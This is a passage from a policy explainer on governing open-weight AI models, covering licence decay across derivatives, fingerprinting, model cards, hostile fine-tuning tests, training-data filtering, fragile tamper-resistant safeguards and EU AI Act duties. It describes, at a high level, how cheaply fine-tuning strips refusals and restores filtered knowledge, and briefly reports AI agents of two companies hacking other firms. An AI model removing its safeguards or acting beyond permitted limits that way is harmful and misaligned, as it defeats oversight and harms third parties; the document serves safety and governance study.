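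A developer can attach ethical-use restrictions to a model, but models derived from it often don't show them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face. It identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and followed 133,812 models derived from them, directly or through other derivatives. The share that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.3 steps of derivation. At that rate, only about a fifth of the models three steps from the original would still show one.

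Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied to a model. An outsider could do so for 38% of descendants after one step. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 9% by the seventh. A restriction may still apply in law when its text is missing, and the gap doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. But a company that wanted to follow the original developer's restrictions could not learn from the public record what they were.

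Licence restrictions get lost because uploaders have to restate them by hand for each derived model. Xu and colleagues compared this with Python packages, which list the packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. Licence terms weakened there too, but did not collapse with distance from the original package. Xu and colleagues also modelled two remedies. Automatically copying the parent model's licence helped only if the website enforced it almost perfectly, because many models have an ancestor with no licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked even with moderate enforcement.

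Licence restrictions are also lost when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project had a permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Projects kept licences written for AI, which ban particular uses, in 0.4% of cases. These figures may overstate how many programmers broke the rules, because the researchers found models by searching for their names in the projects' code. A program that merely fetches a model from its original page may not be redistributing it.

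Even a restriction that everybody can read may be hard to enforce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give several reasons:

- Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights to use the model, which conflict with a separate list of forbidden uses.
- American courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and never agreed to.
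- Open-source licences rest on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights, since it requires a human author.
- The developer usually has no way to detect a breach.

A use restriction is therefore most useful against a known company with something to lose. It may also give the developer grounds to ask a website's operator to remove a derivative model.

### Tracing copies and learning from other sources

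A fingerprint identifies the model itself, whereas an output watermark marks the text a model writes. The fingerprint may be an unusual response the developer trained into the model, or a faint pattern in the weights. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to test statistically whether the models were trained independently. This test requires no preparation before release.

Casper and colleagues report that comparing two models takes little compute, but that mapping how models are related on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. These methods also handle some derivatives badly, including models merged from several parents and models whose makers hide their origin.

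The bank's bigger problem is that the developer can check for a fingerprint only if it has the model's file or can at least question the model, and it can do neither with the criminals' private copy. Fingerprints would help if the criminals were paying for an "uncensored" chatbot run by somebody else. The developer could then question the chatbot, perhaps show that it was a version of its own model, and complain to the company hosting it.

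Few developers appear to use these techniques. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, and for several image and video models often used to make deepfakes. They found no mention of any method of tracing the model. Some developers may trace their models without saying so, but a regulator could not assume they do.

A developer can also watch for derivatives that people publish openly. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and many of their makers do not hide this purpose. The developer can report these models to the sites hosting them, although sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Removal makes harmful versions harder for a casual user to find, but it doesn't show the developer who has already downloaded them.

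Tse and colleagues suggest two further sources of information. The first is abuse of comparable hosted systems. If a developer also hosts its open model and sees customers asking for messages that impersonate a bank, people with private copies are probably doing the same. This evidence is skewed, though, because criminals who fear detection have the most reason to avoid the hosted version. The second is shared incident reporting, in which developers, hosting sites and victims warn one another. This would work well in the bank's case, because other banks can use the fifty messages to block the fraud without knowing which model wrote them. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such signals can reveal types of misuse but do not restore the developer's ability to see how people use its model.

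### Telling downstream users what they need to know

Documentation is entirely within the developer's power. Most open models come with a model card, a page that describes what the model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Item | Share of the 500 models |
| --- | --- |
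| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 75.2% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information comes from Chae and colleagues' search for safety-related keywords, so it can include cards that mention a danger without giving any useful information about it. Many cards contained a warning that the model might produce harmful content but no account of what the developer had tested, which failures it saw or under what conditions the safeguards failed. Cards also rarely indicated whether a model was trained on another model's output, so a company building on the model could not tell where the model's refusals or flaws came from.

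Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, so demand from users has evidently not been enough to produce good documentation. The amount of safety information depended mainly on who had made the model, with Meta and Google providing more than Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention the company's usage policy for Qwen.

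Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card covering a model's ancestry, safety training and observed failures, along with a standard use policy and a licence that incorporates it. They consider the objection that people ignore mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices, and reply that the cards' readers are mostly developers with the skill to use the information. This is plausible for a company choosing a model for its chatbot. But nobody has yet shown that better cards reduce misuse, and Chae and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also recommend outside audits, because a developer can describe its own model too favourably.

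### Which duties survive publication

| Duty | Once a copy is on a private machine | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know the users | Impossible | Identify customers of its own hosted version |
| Log use | Impossible | Study its hosted version for patterns of abuse |
| Suspend abusers | Impossible | Ask other hosts to suspend them |
| Filter outputs | Weakened | Publish a filter for those willing to run it |
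| Mark AI-generated content | Weakened | Supply marking tools to companies that build on the model |
| Report incidents | Survives for incidents it learns of | Invite reports and pass them on |
| Correct faults | Weakened | Publish a corrected version and announce it |
| Withdraw the model | Impossible | Stop distributing it and ask other sites to do the same |
| Inform downstream users | Survives | Publish and update the documentation |

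Lawmakers can keep several of the weakened duties workable by requiring actions rather than results. A developer can publish a correction within a week of confirming a fault and report each serious incident it hears about, even though it cannot ensure that every copy is corrected or promise to detect every incident.

A duty worded this way is light even for a student who has published a small translation model. The student would need to have a contact address and, very occasionally, email the regulator about a known incident.

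## What safety work can be required before the weights are published?

A model near the frontier needs much more checking before release than a small translation model does. Because developers lose control of a model once they release it, Tse and colleagues want them to do most of the safety work beforehand, some of it before training begins. A law could require a developer to test what an attacker could turn the model into, keep hazardous material out of the training data, build in safeguards that resist removal, or let outsiders examine the model.

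### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

A developer that tests only the version it plans to upload learns little about the versions other people will make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher test that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, then measured the result.

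The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished one a good deal further. The researchers first made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model to do better at biology with a web browser, and separately at hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

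For comparison, the researchers used three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a danger level in its own safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Hostile gpt-oss against o3 | Hostile gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-on biological knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
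| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | Three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking competitions, professional level | Worse | Not compared |

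The extra hacking training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. No model in the study, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the hostile versions stayed below High.

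The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk from other open models, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

The result also depends on the attacker developers assume, which they often describe vaguely or not at all. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Specifying these in advance, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial, would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the scores.

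Such findings go out of date quickly. Eleven months after the gpt-oss study, an open model completed an entire simulated attack in the tests by AISI and CAISI. Closed models are also rated as riskier than before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. A score below o3 was reassuring in 2025 because o3 was itself below High, but a score slightly below GPT-5.6 is very little evidence that a model is safe.

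When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, has since reported one for Inkling, which it published in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, these figures imply about 1.1 × 10^25 training operations, slightly above the EU's compute threshold.

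Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. The company found these versions no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at Inkling's launch that the company would release Inkling-Small's weights only after testing.

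This seems to have been a lighter test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals but not training them to excel at biology or hacking. It also published its conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the result was. Unlike OpenAI's comparison of scores, the company's assessment considered whether features such as image and audio input might make a harmful ability easier to use.

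Tse and colleagues say developers must test a frontier model with hostile fine-tuning before releasing it openly. They also ask developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference increases as models grow. They recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training method, the model's tools or how they release it.

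### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Testing measures a danger but does not reduce it. The best-supported way to make a lasting reduction is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched each document for suspect terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged about 8% of documents. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

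The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one. When they had to assess each answer separately, their scores were no better than chance.

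Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of text. Models with the best safeguards added after training resisted for less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the added safeguards.

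O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce the models' performance on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. But they left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because both overlap so much with the hazardous material. A hospital laboratory would be most likely to notice missing knowledge in those two fields.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An open model connected to a search engine could find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information needs the model less. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, in which a model might combine hundreds of sources. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge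 of a field may be bad at searching for information about it, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Having to run 10,000 steps also seems unlikely to stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They place more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material, since the texts and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

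Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that process protein sequences instead of text. These models are small, and developers usually publish their weights. The largest in the study had 3 billion parameters and took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as in earlier studies of language models. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the largest model's predictions for some other families hardly changed.

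Further training on the removed sequences undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The scarcity of data, which O'Brien and colleagues hope will prevent such retraining, offers little protection when the removed material is public.

A newer method tries to strengthen filtering by suppressing a subject throughout the main training run. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on a billion-parameter model, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one whose training data had only been filtered. Stronger suppression also reduced the model's other knowledge somewhat, though this trade-off improved in larger models. If the same factor of 20 applied to the $100 estimate, an attacker would need about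 $2,000, which is still cheap, so the main obstacle would remain the data.

Partial filtering appears to do very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and also cut several general biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology. A law that only required developers to "filter hazardous data" would therefore be satisfied by a method that had no visible effect as well as by one that worked.

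Filtering works best for knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents. It is much less effective at preventing rudeness or making a model unwilling to help criminals. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much filtering helps against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Thinking Machines adds that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty with dual-use knowledge but still argues that filtering is safer than relying on safeguards that developers add later.

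### Safeguards that are meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make a finished model resist tampering. Some methods are meant to make its refusals harder to remove. Others, known as unlearning, are meant to erase some of its knowledge.

These methods have proved fragile. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose them often claim they can resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens. More resistant methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. According to Tse and colleagues, studies of unlearning suggest that it often hides knowledge without removing it.

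The tests are unreliable too. A safeguard that withstands one kind of modification may fail against another, and small changes in a test can alter the result. Researchers don't agree on whether to measure resistance in steps, tokens, computing power or effort. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well.

No developer could comply with a law that demanded a tamper-proof model, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. It would make more sense to require developers to report how much modification their safeguards withstood and who tested them. Even fragile safeguards can complement filtering training data. When O'Brien and colleagues added one to a filtered model, the model became worse at extracting hazardous answers from text it was given, though no combination they tried withstood every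 attack.

A more ambitious idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during training and remove that part before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Letting outsiders examine the model

An auditor who can only send requests to a model sees roughly what a customer sees. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open models need full access to the weights and internal workings, because attackers will have it too. Modifying a model gives a better estimate of its maximum capabilities than ordinary prompting, which only establishes a minimum.

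OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on the four outside biology tests, which covered both the original gpt-oss and the hostile versions. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming or sabotage by the model. None found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. But Thinking Machines describes the fine-tuning study as its own work, so outsiders must rely on the company's account of the result that matters most in an open release.

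Full access may be easier to arrange for an open model than a closed one, since the developer already plans to publish the weights. The auditor still needs good security, because a bad result could put the model in the red zone and stop the release.

Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and the separate document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none specified what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

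Developers can learn more by opening access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders hosted access first, then letting approved users fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Vetted researchers could also study the model's internal workings before the public gets the weights. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. A law that required staged release would have to specify that evidence, or developers could treat each stage as a formality.

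### What a regulator could check and a small laboratory could afford

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can download them and repeat the developer's tests without asking permission. This might expose a developer that had made only a weak attempt to attack its own model, but it would come too late to stop the release. To prevent a dangerous release, a regulator would need the weights beforehand, or an auditor it trusted to test them.

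Cryptography might eventually let developers prove their test results while keeping a model's weights and training data private. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof could show that a particular model had taken a particular test and received a certain score, but not that the test was any good.

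Filtering is hard to verify from the training data, which may run to trillions of tokens. A regulator could more easily test whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge and still lacks it after a fixed amount of further training. Documentation is the easiest to check, at least for completeness, because a regulator can quickly see whether a report describes the imagined attacker, names the comparison models and gives the scores.

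The cost of filtering depends on whether a laboratory trains its own model. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter for a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, which would cost about $12,000 at the rental price of $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. O'Brien and colleagues also published their code, so a laboratory that can afford to train a model of that size can probably afford to filter its data. But many small developers fine-tune somebody else's model and have no control over its training data, so a duty to filter would have to fall on whoever trained the original model.

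Basic hostile testing is cheap because the attacks themselves are cheap, which is also why safeguards are weak. Casper and colleagues note that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and a developer can run the same attack as a test for the same price. Evaluating the resulting model can cost far more. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had specialists with doctorates write problems based on laboratory procedures that were not available online, then had 12 experts take the test for comparison. Few small laboratories could do this, let alone imitate an attacker with a million dollars. A public body could provide shared tests, but it would have to keep the questions private, since a model trained on similar questions may appear more capable than it is.

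*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that regulators weigh what they would learn from an evaluation against the burden it imposes, and look for less burdensome tests that work equally well. For a small laboratory, this could mean starting with a cheap shared test of its model with the refusals removed. If the model failed beginner-level tasks, the laboratory could document the result and publish the weights. Only a model that came close to a dangerous level of capability would need expert testing and a full-access audit.

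Most small models would probably never come close to a dangerous level, so this approach would avoid much of the dispute over compliance costs. The hard case is a small laboratory whose model does come close. The laboratory may be unable to pay for the audit, but that doesn't make its model less dangerous. Either a public institute would have to pay for the audit, or the laboratory would have to hold back the weights.

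## What does EU law require of open-weight developers?

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and little else, if the model's licence is free enough. The Act's binding safety duties for models, including testing for danger, apply only to those with systemic risk, and an open licence does not exempt developers from them.

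### Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market?

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Since this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at ten times the threshold, and an unusually versatile model could qualify below it.

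This first test probably excludes most of the open models that people download. Most have fewer than a billion parameters, and few models that small are likely to exceed 10^23 training operations, though one trained on tens of trillions of tokens could. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering study took only about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because it decided that the Act should not cover models that universities and non-profits train purely for research.

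The obligations apply only if the developer also places the model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public site for download counts, even if it is free, and the Commission holds the developer responsible, not the site. The Act covers developers wherever they are based, so it applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as Mistral. But the developer must supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear when a hobbyist's upload meets that condition. The Commission intends to judge such cases individually.

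A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's "provider" under the Act and owes the duties instead.

### Is it free and open-source?

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act exempt open-source models from some duties. To qualify, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines explain which licence terms and business practices are compatible with this:

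| Term or practice | Does the model keep the exemption? |
| --- | --- |
| Users must credit the developer or share changed versions on the same terms | Yes |
| The licence forbids uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and non-discriminatory |
| The developer verifies who is downloading the model | Yes, if it does so fairly and uses personal data only for security |
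| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| The licence allows only research or non-commercial use | No |
| Companies need another licence once they have a certain number of users | No |
| Academic use is free but commercial use costs money | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own website, which charges users or shows them advertisements | No |

The permissive licences that DeepSeek and Qwen use should meet the licence condition for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably fails, because it requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Selling hosted access should not disqualify a developer that also offers the weights for free, since the Commission objects only when the paid service is the sole way to get the model.

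Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Commission's test does not require training code and allows some bans on dangerous uses. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work in its licence and keep the legal exemption.

### What does the exemption waive?

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
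| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

Exempt developers must still publish information about a model's use that covers its capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and what a company needs to build it into a product. A good model card could include all of this. But exempt developers don't have to keep the record of tests and results that closed developers must have ready for regulators.

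The exemption from appointing a representative may save small developers outside Europe the most trouble. The 2024 text of Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, requires a representative to check the developer's compliance and keep the developer's technical documentation for ten years. The representative must also stop representing the developer if it believes the developer is breaking the law.

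The copyright policy and data summary, which have little to do with preventing misuse, remain compulsory because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

### Does the model have systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross this threshold, even if training has not begun. Thinking Machines' Inkling is just above the threshold by the usual estimate, so it would not qualify for the open-source exemption unless the company persuaded the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

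The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell roughly 6% short of the threshold, so whether the model crosses it can depend on how computing is counted. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and any computing used to generate private training data. The computing used to train specialist models counts if a developer combines their weights, but not if the developer trains a new model on their outputs. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of up to 30%, far larger than V4-Pro's shortfall.

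A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and meet the full duties while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so this argument becomes easier to make as other models improve. A developer cannot succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models because other people can remove the safeguards.

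The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power is useful for efficient models such as Kimi K2.5, but the heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. An open model's weights may already be public by then.

### What if someone modifies the model?

The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as the new version's provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to put a newly trained model above the systemic-risk threshold.

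Modifiers who cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels, so almost all derivatives on Hugging Face create no duties for their makers.

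Someone who modifies an ordinary model enough to incur legal duties is responsible only for the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification increases danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so someone could make a highly capable model much easier to misuse while using far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that such a person had significantly changed the systemic risk, but it would still have to find them.

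In practice, the original developer has to plan for small modifications. The Commission holds anyone who makes a large modification responsible because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how it would change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals.

### What does the Code of Practice add?

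A company that signs the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission will mostly check whether it is doing so. The Commission may also reduce a fine if the company has kept commitments in the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following official European standards will, once they exist.

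Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all of which have published open-weight models, among the signatories of the code of practice. It reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign. Meta had announced its refusal by July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

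The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make the presumption of systemic risk easier to contest. Otherwise, developers of models well behind the frontier could face rules designed for the leading developers.

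Before releasing a model, signatories must evaluate it at least as thoroughly as the people likely to misuse it could, with fine-tuning where appropriate. OpenAI's hostile training of gpt-oss is an example. Safeguards must be strong enough for the planned method of distribution, taking account of attacks such as fine-tuning. One suggested safeguard is to withhold the weights at first. A developer that cannot show that the risks are acceptable must not release the model.

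Signatories also have to protect the weights from theft, but only until they publish them. They are exempt if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption is a marginal-risk test of the kind Kapoor and colleagues proposed, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

After release, the chapter requires developers to monitor the model in products they run themselves, but not to watch what people do with private copies. For other uses, the suggested methods include collecting feedback, offering rewards for reported flaws, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access.

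The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

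In the bank-fraud example, the bank's letter might start a 15-day reporting deadline if the losses were serious enough and the model had systemic risk. The developer would report what it knew and mark the rest as missing. Under the chapter, developers should also look for incidents in police reports, news and social media, which they can do without seeing anyone's private use of the model.

The chapter is harder to apply when a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. It then calls on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but an open-weight developer can do little more than stop offering the file.

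Small and medium-sized companies can report in less detail and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. They can also ask for help with outside testing from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But they still have to assess the model and keep its risks acceptable.

A developer can skip outside evaluations and the public summary of its safety report for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and there must be no other reason to expect materially more risk.

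This mainly helps companies that release weaker variants of models they have already assessed. To use another company's model as the reference, a developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, and downloading the weights provides only part of it. The developer may also disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. These gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next.

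If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the assessments they skipped, even if their own model's weights are already public.

### How is the EU enforcing these rules?

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve.

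Developers of models placed on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Moonshot can use this extra time for Kimi K2, which it published in July 2025, but not for its later models. The Commission doesn't expect developers to retrain older models if retraining is impossible or if they have lost some of the information about the training data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Companies that build on a model can now also complain to the Commission about its developer. This could help a company that adopted an open model and found no summary of its training data.

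In the best-known inquiry, the AI Office was investigating two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman had said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

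That inquiry will test the Act's reach over developers outside Europe, but it concerns the companies' own agents. For open-weight developers, the Commission's most useful powers are those it can use before release, such as asking for the risk assessment or testing the model itself.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, has changed little for developers of open-weight models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the open-source exemption for documentation. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main changes to other parts of the Act. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These delays mostly help companies that use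 models in such systems.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. This addresses one of the clearest harms from small open image models. Because the ban applies to AI systems, its effect on someone who publishes only a model's weights is less certain.

### Is the open-source exemption well designed?

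One complaint is that the exemption is too vague. The Commission responded by adding detail to its draft guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version gives more examples of acceptable licences and explains monetisation more clearly. These changes help developers who use a standard licence such as Apache 2.0.

Developers who write their own safety restrictions have less certainty. They must decide whether a use they forbid poses a "significant" risk and whether the ban is proportionate. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer that guesses wrong may have needed a European representative and technical documents from the day it released the model. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave out restrictions on misuse, although such restrictions are weak safeguards anyway.

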